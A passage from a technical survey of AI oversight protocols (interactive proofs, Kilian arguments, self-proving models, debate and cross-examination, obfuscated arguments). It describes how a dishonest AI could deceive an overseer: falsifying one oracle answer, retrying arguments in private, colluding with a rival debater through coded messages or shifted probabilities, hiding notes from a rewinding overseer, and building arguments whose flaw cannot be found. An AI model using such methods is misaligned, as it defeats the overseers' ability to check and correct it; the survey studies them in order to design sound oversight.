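where polylog(S) is some power of the logarithm of S. The AI's time is polynomial in S. For a circuit with a trillion gates in 10,000 layers, the overseer's work grows with the 10,000 and only very slowly with the trillion. The saving disappears if the computation is one long chain of steps, because D is then about as large as S. The circuit must also be regular enough for a small program to generate its description, since the overseer has no time to read it gate by gate.

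### Committing before the questions

In 1992 Joe Kilian gave a protocol that works for deep computations too, and for any NP claim whose certificate the AI has. The AI first rewrites the certificate as a probabilistically checkable proof. In this format, a false claim causes inconsistencies throughout the text, so a reader who checks a few random positions will probably find one.

The overseer cannot simply ask the AI for the symbols at those positions, because the AI could invent suitable answers once it knew the questions. Kilian's protocol prevents this with a hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short one, and takes four messages:

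1. The overseer picks a hash function and sends it to the AI.
2. The AI splits its rewritten proof into, say, 2²⁰ (about a million) pieces and hashes each one. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains. This "root" of the hash tree is all that it sends.
3. The overseer sends a list of random positions.
4. The AI sends the pieces at those positions, along with the 20 neighbouring hashes on each piece's path up the tree. The overseer recomputes the root from them, compares it with the one from the second message, and checks that the pieces are consistent with each other.

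To change a piece after seeing the questions, the AI would need a collision, a pair of different strings with the same hash. Collisions exist because there are more long strings than short ones. An AI with unlimited computing power could find them, so the protocol is secure only if the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that no efficient algorithm finds a collision. This weaker guarantee is called computational soundness, and cryptographers call a protocol that has it an argument. They reserve "proof" for protocols with statistical soundness, which holds against any cheater.

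Collision resistance appears to be a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Nobody knows how to build a collision-resistant hash function from a one-way function. Daniel Simon showed in 1998 that no construction can succeed if it uses the one-way function only as a black box.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, explains that Silvio Micali removed the conversation from Kilian's protocol with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The prover computes the verifier's random questions itself, by applying a hash function to its own messages. The AI can then publish one short argument that anyone can check. The security proof treats the hash function as a random function, which no real hash function is. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* used Micali's arguments to construct schemes that are secure with a random function but insecure with every real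 hash function.

Those schemes are artificial, but removing the conversation also creates a practical problem for an overseer. In Kilian's protocol, the AI must commit to its proof before it sees the questions, so it can't change the proof if they expose an error. In Micali's, it can discard a failed attempt in private, change its proof slightly and try again. If a false argument passes with a probability of one in 2⁴⁰, an AI that can make about a trillion attempts will probably find one that passes, so the overseer has to require a much smaller error probability.

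### Models trained to prove their answers

In 2024, Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum proposed training a model to act as the prover. Their self-proving models give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It can include the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as proof. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor exceeds 53, and the verifier only has to check that 53 divides both. This proof takes a single message, but harder problems may require the model and verifier to exchange several.

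The guarantee covers individual answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the verifier checks each answer when the trained model produces it. A high benchmark score gives a user no such assurance about the next answer. According to Chen, Kalai and Xi, soundness is standard and covers every input and every prover, including a model that has learned to deceive. Completeness holds only on average over a distribution of inputs. On unusual inputs the model may fail to prove correct answers, and the user then has to do without them.

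Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that people have to write the verifier by hand. Training teaches a model to produce proofs that a known verifier accepts, but it does not extend the range of problems for which such a verifier exists. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda for this area, *Computational Complexity Theory*, still lists as an open question how well the problems with provable guarantees match those that arise in deployment.

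### When the computation consults a person

Much of what people want from AI depends on human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi give the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract, which a person would have to read passage by passage to judge. Judging the draft can be described as a computation that goes through the contract and queries a person about each passage. The person is an oracle, whose answers the computation can use but not inspect. A large outside database, such as the web, can also be an oracle.

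A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute considers this necessary for any result on interactive proofs to be relevant to AI safety. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. In the worked example, the overseer ended by evaluating P at x = 5 and y = 3, although x and y were supposed to be bits. It could do this only because it had a formula for the program's misbehaviour. Nobody has a formula for a lawyer's judgment. A lawyer can assess passage 0 and passage 1, but the polynomial through those two assessments would also have to be evaluated at points such as 5, where there is no passage to assess.

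Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no protocol can efficiently verify every computation that uses a random oracle. A random oracle answers each new question with independent coin tosses and repeats its answer if asked again. If the computation asks t questions, the verifier must in general ask a number proportional to t. This holds however many messages the prover and verifier exchange, and even if the prover is an efficient algorithm.

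Their hard case uses parity. Suppose a computation depends on the answers to a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. A dishonest AI picks one question at random, pretends the answer is the opposite of the real one, and follows the honest prover's instructions as if that were true, so it reports the wrong parity. The overseer can discover the lie only by asking that question. The AI's messages don't reveal it, because the answers look like coin tosses with or without the reversal. An overseer who asks 10,000 of the million questions therefore misses the reversed answer 99% of the time, and is then as likely to accept the false claim as a true one.

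Cheating this way takes hardly more computing power than honesty, so cryptographic assumptions do not help. Barbara and colleagues also show that, for claims that a certificate exists whose validity depends on t oracle answers, the AI's messages can't in general be much shorter than the certificate.

Human judgments are not random, and few tasks are like parity, where changing any one bit of the input changes the answer. The theorem does not rule out protocols that exploit some regularity in the task or in the oracle.

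### Tasks that survive a few wrong answers

In July 2026 Chen, Kalai and Xi presented protocols for two such cases. In one, the computation is robust: its output stays the same, on every input, if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. This makes spot checks useful. Suppose that a computation asks a million questions and tolerates errors in 1% of the answers. If the AI's record of the answers is bad enough to change the output, more than 1% of the answers must be wrong. The chance that 460 random checks all miss the wrong answers is then below

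$$0.99^{460}\approx 0.0098,$$

so the overseer catches the AI with a probability of more than 99%. The number of checks depends on the fraction of wrong answers and not on the total, so 460 would also be enough for a billion questions.

Spot checks work only if the AI cannot alter its record after learning which answers the overseer will check. The overseer must also know that the AI recorded the right questions and that the final output follows from the answers. The protocols meet these requirements differently. In the table, ℓ is the number of questions the computation asks, D is the depth of its circuit, and 2^(−σ) is the chance of accepting a false claim. The entries omit constant and logarithmic factors, question length, and the size of the cryptographic keys.

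| Setting | Overseer's time | Questions the overseer asks | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no question depends on an earlier answer | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε | Statistical, no assumption |
| Robust computation, questions in d levels that depend on earlier answers | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε | Statistical, no assumption |
| Robust computation, questions may depend on earlier answers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Computational, collision-resistant hashing |
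| Any computation with a low-degree oracle | n | 1 | Computational, hardness of a lattice problem |

If no question depends on an earlier answer, the input alone determines the correct record, so the AI cannot adapt it. The AI and the overseer use an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long text and rejects the text if it is far from every valid one. The overseer gets the entries at those positions from the AI and asks the oracle the questions in them directly. A doubly-efficient proof then confirms that the computation really produces these questions.

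When later questions depend on earlier answers, a small lie early on can change what the AI should be asked later, giving it many possible records to choose from. Chen, Kalai and Xi make the AI send a checksum for each level of questions at the start. They take the checksums from error-correcting codes, so at most one record close to the right one matches the checksum, and this fixes the record without any cryptography.

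With cryptography, the protocol is much simpler. The AI commits to its whole record with a hash tree, then uses Kilian's protocol to show that, given the recorded answers, the computation makes the recorded queries and accepts. The overseer then opens 2/ε random entries and checks each with the oracle. For ε = 1%, a bad record passes all 200 checks about 13% of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the total error is at most one half, but more checks or repetitions reduce it.

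The remaining protocol drops robustness but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The overseer picks a random point, has the AI reveal the values of both polynomials there, and checks the resulting answer against the oracle's. If the polynomials encode even one wrong answer, they almost certainly fail this test, for the same reason that a false polynomial fails at x = 5. Security depends on the hardness of the short integer solution problem, which is to find small whole-number multiples of given random vectors that add up to zero modulo a fixed number.

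Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, so this protocol could apply to an AI that draws on a fixed collection of documents. But the overseer must query the polynomial at points that correspond to no entry in the database. Someone trustworthy has to compute those values, and the standard method requires going through the entire database. The protocol does not apply to a human judge, because such points have no meaning to a person.

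The two protocols without assumptions save human judgments more than computing time. With a million questions, ε = 1% and a circuit of depth 1,000, the term εℓD is ten million, more than the number of questions. An overseer can lower this term by treating the computation as less robust than it is, but must then ask the oracle more questions. The protocols may still be worthwhile, since an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than an hour of computing.

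### Which tasks are robust?

Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that robustness is natural when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer isn't very reliable. They suggest that adding redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to make this precise and which realistic oversight tasks qualify.

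The contract example shows how difficult this can be. If a contract is good only when every passage is good, one reversed answer can make a bad contract look good. Asking about each passage many times doesn't solve the problem. In a contract with 10,000 passages, an AI that wants to hide one bad passage has to falsify only about half of the answers on that passage, or one in 20,000 overall. Finding such a small share of errors by random checks takes more than 10,000 questions, so the overseer might as well ask about every passage once. Redundancy helps more if the conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence and changing a few of them couldn't overturn it.

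An honest AI could also fail. The protocols give it access to the same oracle as the overseer, but in practice it would have to predict most of the human answers. Even if its predictions match the person's answers 99.9% of the time, 460 checks have about a 37% chance of finding at least one mismatch, and the protocols reject after a single mismatch. An overseer could tolerate a few mismatches but would then need more checks. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) allows for a similar problem, in which the prover and the verifier get different results on the same input, though its protocols verify statistical properties of a model instead of a computation.

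### Signed answers

In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) get around the impossibility theorem without restricting the task. In their protocol, the oracle attaches a digital signature to each question and answer. The AI collects the signed answers and uses an argument like Kilian's to show that it has a complete record in which every signature is valid and the computation accepts. The overseer never has to consult the oracle. The construction assumes only collision-resistant hash functions and a trustworthy signer who keeps the key secret.

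This suits a laboratory that signs its measurements or a secure chip that signs entries from a database. It helps less when the overseer has little human judgment to draw on, because somebody has to give and sign every answer the computation uses, all million of them in the example above.

Chiesa and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an AI could prove a claim about confidential data, such as a secret molecule, in zero knowledge, which means without revealing anything except that the claim is true. They prove that this is impossible in general for computations with a random oracle, even if the overseer works for as long as the computation itself takes. For example, an AI might claim that a molecule passes every one of a series of tests. A dishonest AI could pick a random molecule and act as if it had passed. The overseer can expose this only by testing that molecule, which requires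 knowing its structure, so an honest AI must reveal the structure. Signed answers remove this obstacle as well, because the overseer can rely on the laboratory's signature instead of submitting the molecule for testing.

### Proofs and arguments in the five worlds

Proofs with statistical soundness are safe in all of Impagliazzo's worlds. This covers the interactive proofs behind IP = PSPACE, doubly-efficient proofs and the two cryptography-free protocols for robust computations. Even in Algorithmica, an AI cannot make an overseer accept a false claim in these protocols, except with a small probability that each protocol allows. They remain useful there because they reduce the overseer's work from a large polynomial to little more than the time needed to read the input.

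The worlds differ in how much an honest AI can prove. Doubly-efficient proofs let it prove whatever it can compute with a suitable circuit. But to show that a program has no bad input, the prover in the worked example had to sum over all inputs, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this in any of the worlds. In Algorithmica, the overseer can check directly whether a bad input exists. In the other worlds, there may be safe programs that an efficient AI cannot prove safe, even through an interactive proof.

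Hash-based arguments fail in Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland. These worlds have no one-way functions and therefore no collision-resistant hash functions, so an AI could change its committed record after seeing the overseer's questions. Minicrypt and Cryptomania do not guarantee collision-resistant hash functions either, since nobody has derived them from one-way functions or public-key encryption alone, and neither does Obfustopia. The arguments work in these three worlds only if collision-resistant hashing also exists, which it does if factoring or certain lattice problems are as hard as they seem. The low-degree protocol needs a lattice problem to be hard in any case. The overseer must also pick a hash function that the AI cannot break. That assumption has looked less safe since December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography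 now in use.

The theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan holds whichever complexity assumptions are true, because its dishonest prover needs no more computing power than an honest one. When a single AI's claim depends on many human judgments and any one of them could change the result, an overseer has no general way to avoid asking for nearly all of them. A second AI with an incentive to point out the one wrong answer would remove the need to ask for so many.

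## Debate between two AIs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a method of oversight in which two AIs compete to expose each other's errors. Each AI answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The overseer acts as judge and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train a model by having it play against copies of itself, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go.

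Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions Bali's beaches, because each debater makes only the reply it thinks is strongest, and a debater who changes the subject loses. The judge therefore sees only one path through a large tree of possible arguments.

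The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. In a small experiment, they used a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% of the time when two agents arguing for different digits chose the pixels.

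### One path through a million leaves

Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 primes below 2²⁰. The true number is 82,025, and Alice has wrongly counted 8,633, the product of 89 and 97, as prime. The judge would have to test about a million numbers to check her total directly.

In a debate, Alice must instead divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are 43,391 primes in the lower half and 38,635 in the upper half. Bob has done his own count and knows that the lower half contains only 43,390, so he picks that half. Alice then divides the 43,391 into 23,001 and 20,390, and Bob again picks the lower half, which really contains 23,000. Each step halves the range, so after 20 steps only the number 8,633 is left, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge tests it and finds that it is not, so Alice loses.

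However Alice had divided her totals, Bob would always have had a false half to pick, because two true counts cannot add up to a false one. If her original total had been right, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob could not have won. In both cases, the judge only does 20 additions and tests one number.

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

In the general case, the judge is an efficient program H that reads the question q and the debaters' statements. Alice can force a win if

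$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1,$$

that is, if she has a first statement such that, for every reply of Bob's, she has a further statement, and so on until H accepts. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE.

With optimal play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE because the debaters can repeatedly halve the computation they disagree about. A computation with a polynomial amount of memory may run for exponentially many steps, but one debater, Alice, can state what the memory contains at the halfway point, and the other, Bob, can choose which half to dispute. After polynomially many halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debate cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because deciding who can force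 a win in a game with polynomially many moves is a PSPACE problem.

A single prover reaches the same class through IP = PSPACE, but only if the verifier can evaluate a formula at points such as x = 5 that don't correspond to any real input. A debate judge never has to do this, because every path ends at an ordinary question. In the example, we could replace "Is this number prime?" with "Would a lawyer approve this passage?" and leave the rest unchanged. The theorem therefore relativizes. The parity problem that a single prover cannot handle is easy for two debaters, because Alice states how many of the million answers are "yes", and after 20 halvings the debate reaches one answer that the judge can check with a person.

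### Debaters with limited computing power

Irving and colleagues assumed that their debaters had unlimited computing power. Real AIs could count the primes below 2²⁰, but counting all the primes of up to 1,000 bits would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite, so an honest Alice could not work out the true total, and an honest Bob could not tell which half had the false count.

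*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers computations that the debaters can run. Such a computation takes T steps, some of which require human judgment. The honest debater should need little more than T steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge asks people should not grow with T.

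Halving already achieves this if the computation uses little memory. The honest debater takes time proportional to T log T, and the judge takes time proportional to S log T, where S is the amount of memory. But if the computation uses a lot of memory, the judge has a lot to read in every round.

Cross-examination removes this cost:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of each human answer.
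2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on, and checks it, asking a person if the step is a human judgment. Alice wins if the step is correct. Otherwise, Bob wins.

If Alice's result is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the entries before it. Bob can find such a step by running the computation himself. The judge's time grows only with the logarithm of T and the length of one question.

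Alice must not be able to change her record once she knows which step Bob disputes. Kilian's protocol uses a hash tree to prevent this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the participants question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. If the debater is a language model, deleting the earlier messages from its context can be enough. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced this kind of questioning, called cross-examination, in 2020. They showed that, when debaters have unlimited computing power, it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check.

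Predicting human answers takes no human time when the debaters do it, so only the judge's questions use any. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who gained great power by slipping a few key phrases into laws he drafted. The legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice the phrases, but an equally skilled opponent would have had to point to only one of them. The protocol also works if Alice comes up with the plan herself. She presents it with a supporting argument, and the debate is about whether that argument passes a careful check.

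None of these results depends on a hardness assumption. They hold in all five of Impagliazzo's worlds because the liar may have unlimited computing power. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins. The results do assume that an honest debater can run the computation and accurately predict what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough and what happens if human judgment is wrong on some questions.

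### When people give different answers

Two people may answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgment as random. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters about that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

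The full protocol goes through the computation one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so the result is random if either number is.
3. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may object. The judge then collects human answers and compares their average with the probability Alice stated.

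If Bob never objects, the last bit decides the debate.

Each of Alice's probabilities may be slightly off without the judge noticing, and over many steps these errors could change the outcome. The theorem therefore requires a limit on how sensitive the computation is to such errors. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every human answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final output by less than Kδ. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to K², and the right side wins with probability at least 3/5, which can be increased by repetition.

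This condition excludes some simple plans. Suppose a contract is good only if people approve all 10,000 of its passages. If the chance that they approve each passage falls from 100% to 99.99%, the chance that they approve the whole contract falls from 100% to about 37%. K is therefore more than 6,000 and K² is about 40 million, far more than the number of passages, so the judge might as well ask about every passage.

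Redundancy solves this problem. If the plan puts each passage to 15 people and takes the majority answer, a small change in the probabilities rarely changes the majority, and K drops to about 7. The debaters predict most of the extra answers, so those take no human time. This redundancy didn't help in the single-AI protocols, but it helps in a debate because Bob can point to the bad passage.

The theorem shows how the required resources grow, but it does not give a practical procedure. With the constants in the published proof, the judge would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question even if K were 1.

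### How much the judge has to read

A judge also spends time reading the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript combined, to decide it correctly. The debaters have unlimited computing power and may write as much as they like.

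Suppose a circuit of s gates solves the problem. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads log₂ s bits for that number and three more for the values Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits. The honest debaters only have to evaluate the circuit, so they don't need unlimited computing power unless the problem has no small circuit.

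If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Each bit has two possible values, so reading it leads to at most two choices for the next bit to read. A judge who reads 10 bits can therefore read at most about 1,000 different positions across all possible debates, and every input bit must be among them. Letting the judge make random choices lowers the log₂ n minimum by at most three bits.

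Alice can also write out the judge's own computation and let Bob point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this trick to show that, for every problem that debate with an efficient judge can decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, a constant multiple of the logarithm of the input length n. The problems that need only O(log n) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice for each input length. They give the example of a million-bit input, which they say requires "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem. This is about right if the judge's program corresponds to a circuit roughly as large as the input. If the circuit grows with the square of the input length, the formula still gives only 43 bits.

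Proving that some problem requires slightly more reading would be a major result. Suppose someone showed that an NP problem needs at least log₂ n + 6 bits. If s is the size of its smallest circuit, then

$$\log_2 n+6\le \log_2 s+3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s\ge 8n.$$

The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for any explicit problem in NP is about 5n gates. Most complexity theorists believe that NP-complete problems need vastly larger circuits, but proving this has been extremely difficult. So for a million-bit input, even a proof that the judge must read 26 bits instead of 20 would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

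### What an honest winner can still choose

A debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and the goal of winning doesn't determine which one it picks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is unsafe by choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance, although nobody asked her about the cause. Her opponent, Bob, gains nothing by objecting, because everything she says is true.

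To measure this freedom, Holland and colleagues return to the protocol for varying human answers. Alice knows whether a hidden statement is true. She raises each probability she reports by Δ if it is true and lowers it by Δ if it is false. As long as Δ stays below 1/(2400K), the shift changes her chance of beating an honest Bob by little more than one percentage point.

Meanwhile, the amount the judge could learn about the hidden fact from the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it levels off. For K = 1, Alice can shift each probability by about 0.04 percentage points. Δ²T then reaches 1 after about six million steps. (The result assumes that the true probabilities stay between 1% and 99%.)

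A partial remedy lets Bob object to Alice's average error over the last W steps as well as to single errors. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, while a steady shift does not. A window of 256 steps can catch a shift of 1/(2400K), and catching a shift half as large takes a window four times as long. The judge has more work because it must check the whole window, and the guarantee covers only steady shifts.

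The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a broader form of this problem in its alignment agenda. Most open-ended requests have a huge number of valid answers, and a model could choose among them in ways that help it later. Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't discourage this, because all of those answers are correct.

### Debate if P equals NP

In Algorithmica, where P equals NP, an overseer does not need debaters for a short debate whose judge is a program. Suppose Alice makes one statement x, Bob replies with y, and the judge runs H(q, x, y). Whether Bob has a winning reply to a given x is an NP question, because running H verifies the reply, so an efficient program can answer it. Whether Alice has a statement to which Bob has no winning reply is then also an NP question, and the overseer can answer it efficiently too. Repeating this argument extends the result to debates with any fixed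 number of statements.

| Statements in the debate | What the debate decides | If P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | P |
| One | NP | P |
| A fixed number k | Level k of the polynomial hierarchy | P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE | PSPACE, which may still be larger than P |

The argument doesn't work for long debates. Suppose the algorithm for NP turns a check that takes t steps into a search that takes t² steps. Eliminating three statements then takes t⁸ steps. Eliminating 20 takes t to the power of about a million steps, which is still polynomial but far too many to run in practice. If the number of statements grows with the length of the question, so does the exponent, and the total is no longer polynomial.

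Nobody knows whether P = NP implies P = PSPACE, so long debates might still help an overseer in Algorithmica. But the debaters would have to play them well, and perfect play in a debate of polynomial length is PSPACE-hard. If P ≠ PSPACE, efficient AIs cannot play perfectly in general.

The short-debate argument also requires the judge to be a program whose code the overseer can analyse. If the judge consults a person, an algorithm for NP cannot supply answers that the person hasn't given. An overseer in Algorithmica would still have to collect a million human answers to compute their parity. Cross-examination requires only one answer, provided that people answer consistently. Doubly-efficient debate therefore saves as much human judgment in Algorithmica as in any other world.

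### Relying on rivalry instead of hardness

Chen and colleagues object that debate also has demanding assumptions: the two AIs must have the right incentives to oppose each other, they must be equally able, and one of them must be truthful. Equal ability matters in an open-ended debate because a much stronger debater can win while arguing for the wrong answer, just as a much stronger Go player can win from a losing position. It matters less in doubly-efficient debate, because an honest debater who can run the computation wins even against a far more powerful liar. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider it much easier in practice to train models towards a strategy like this, which wins against every opponent, than towards one tailored to a particular liar.

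Truthfulness is harder to secure, and here debate compares poorly with cryptography. The assumption that a hash function is collision-resistant concerns a fixed mathematical object that anyone can try to break. If someone succeeds, overseers can switch to another function. The assumption that Bob will expose Alice concerns the behaviour of a particular trained model. UK AISI lists four claims that a developer would have to defend:

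- Training has taught the models to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
- The models will behave similarly once people use them.
- Being right most of the time is safe enough.

The theorems about debate support only the claim about rewards.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that once training is over, people should stop judging debates and trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. If Bob decides not to compete, the overseer may never find out, because his silence could mean either that Alice's answer is correct or that the two models are colluding.

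Cryptography would make collusion easier, because the two models could exchange coded messages in front of the overseer. The shifted probabilities that Holland and colleagues describe are one possible channel. The worlds without one-way functions are safer in this respect.

An overseer can also combine a cryptographic assumption with the assumption that at least one party is honest. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a client sends the same computation to several servers and gets the right result if at least one of them is honest. The version for arbitrary efficient computations also needs collision-resistant hashing. The paper also describes a working prototype for Windows programs. Cross-examination uses independent copies of the debaters instead of hashing.

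*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires neither hashing nor a second AI if the computation is robust. The overseer saves the model's state and restores it before each question, so an answer cannot depend on the other questions. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset.

Whichever assumption an overseer prefers, doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her work in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may have learned shortcuts whose human-readable version would be far too long to produce. The debaters would then have to argue about steps that only they can assess, and Bob might be certain that Alice's argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it.

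## Arguments whose flaw cannot be found

When neither debater can find the mistake in a long argument, the judge may see only correct steps, and the wrong side can win. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people, and called such arguments "obfuscated arguments".

### What happened in the human debates

The debaters argued about physics problems involving, for example, a ball on a string or a train on a circular track. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could not solve the problems themselves. In each round, the debaters made claims and objections, then continued the debate on one disputed claim.

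Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent these. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let the opponent question a debater's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But no rule stopped obfuscated arguments, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

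A debater can build such an argument by picking a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each statement in the same way, with a new subclaim. If the answer is wrong, they soon have a collection of false assumptions that make the answer easy to defend.

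Barnes and Christiano also give a version in pure logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a claim A that neither debater can settle and argues for "A" and "A implies F". (An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false.) She then uses a claim B to split "A" into two steps, and a claim C to split "A implies F". This gives four steps, of which exactly one is false:

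| Facts | The false step |
|---|---|
| A and C are true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true, C is false | If C implies (A implies F), then A implies F |
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A and B are false | If B implies A, then A |

Bob knows that F is false, so he knows one of the steps is false. To find it, he would have to know whether A is true, and then whether B or C is. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of steps but leaves only one false, so after 20 rounds the argument has about a million steps.

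### Large numbers and their factors

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^8632 by 8,633 leaves a remainder of 7,020, so Bob knows that Alice is wrong. He can calculate this remainder with 13 squarings and a few doublings, but he does not learn the factors from it.

Alice argues that 8,633 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 46 and none from 47 to 92. Those two claims would prove it, since a number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, here about 92.9. Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but to find out which, he has to search for the factor, 89.

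That is easy for such a small number, but Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes published as a factoring challenge. Alice can halve the range of possible factors about a thousand times, and Bob would have to choose the right half each time. If he could do this reliably, he could factor the number. Both debaters can easily confirm that RSA-2048 is not prime, so both know Alice is wrong.

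Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice. Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments had no such warning sign. Honest arguments on the same questions were also long, reaching around 30 claims before they were even half written, and an error in any one of many claims could ruin them.

A dishonest Bob can therefore attack a sound argument by saying that it must contain a mistake he can't find. The judge hears the same exchange whether or not Alice is honest, and so must either accept obfuscated arguments or reject long honest ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with efficient debaters, debate is reliable only for problems in MA (NP with a checker that may use random numbers), not for all of PSPACE as they had hoped.

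### Does the liar know where the flaw is?

Obfuscated arguments work only if their flaws are hard to find on average. Alice has to produce the argument, so we can treat her as an efficient algorithm that turns random bits into arguments. A flaw is easy to confirm once pointed out, so finding one is an NP problem on inputs from a samplable distribution. If such problems were hard only on rare inputs, Alice could not reliably produce the hard ones, and a Bob adapted to her would find most of her flaws.

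If Alice knows where the flaw is, perhaps because she multiplied two primes she picked herself, she is producing a hard problem together with its solution. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2019) credits Impagliazzo with observing that this is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. Without them, Bob could recover random bits that would generate the same problem and read off a flaw, as Gauss does with Grouse's problems in Pessiland.

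But Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is. She did not choose the factors of RSA-2048, and her argument about it is just as hard to refute. She only needs a problem that certainly has a solution, although nobody can find it. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that Pessiland contains such problems. (They assume that NP is hard on average at every large input length, and they obtain hardness at infinitely many lengths.)

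Alice can use an instance x of such a problem to defend any false claim F. She argues that x has no solution, and that if x has no solution, then F is true. The implication is vacuously true because x does have a solution, so Bob has to attack the claim that it has none. Alice defends that claim by repeatedly halving the set of possible solutions, and Bob cannot tell which half contains a solution.

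Pass and Venkitasubramaniam do not discuss debate, so this last step is an inference from the definitions. If it is right, obfuscated arguments exist even in Pessiland, and one-way functions are necessary only for a liar who knows where the flaw is. But the argument about x is as contrived as the one about factors, and a judge might learn to reject such arguments. We cannot tell from the definitions whether Pessiland would also contain natural-looking obfuscated arguments, like those about physics.

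### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

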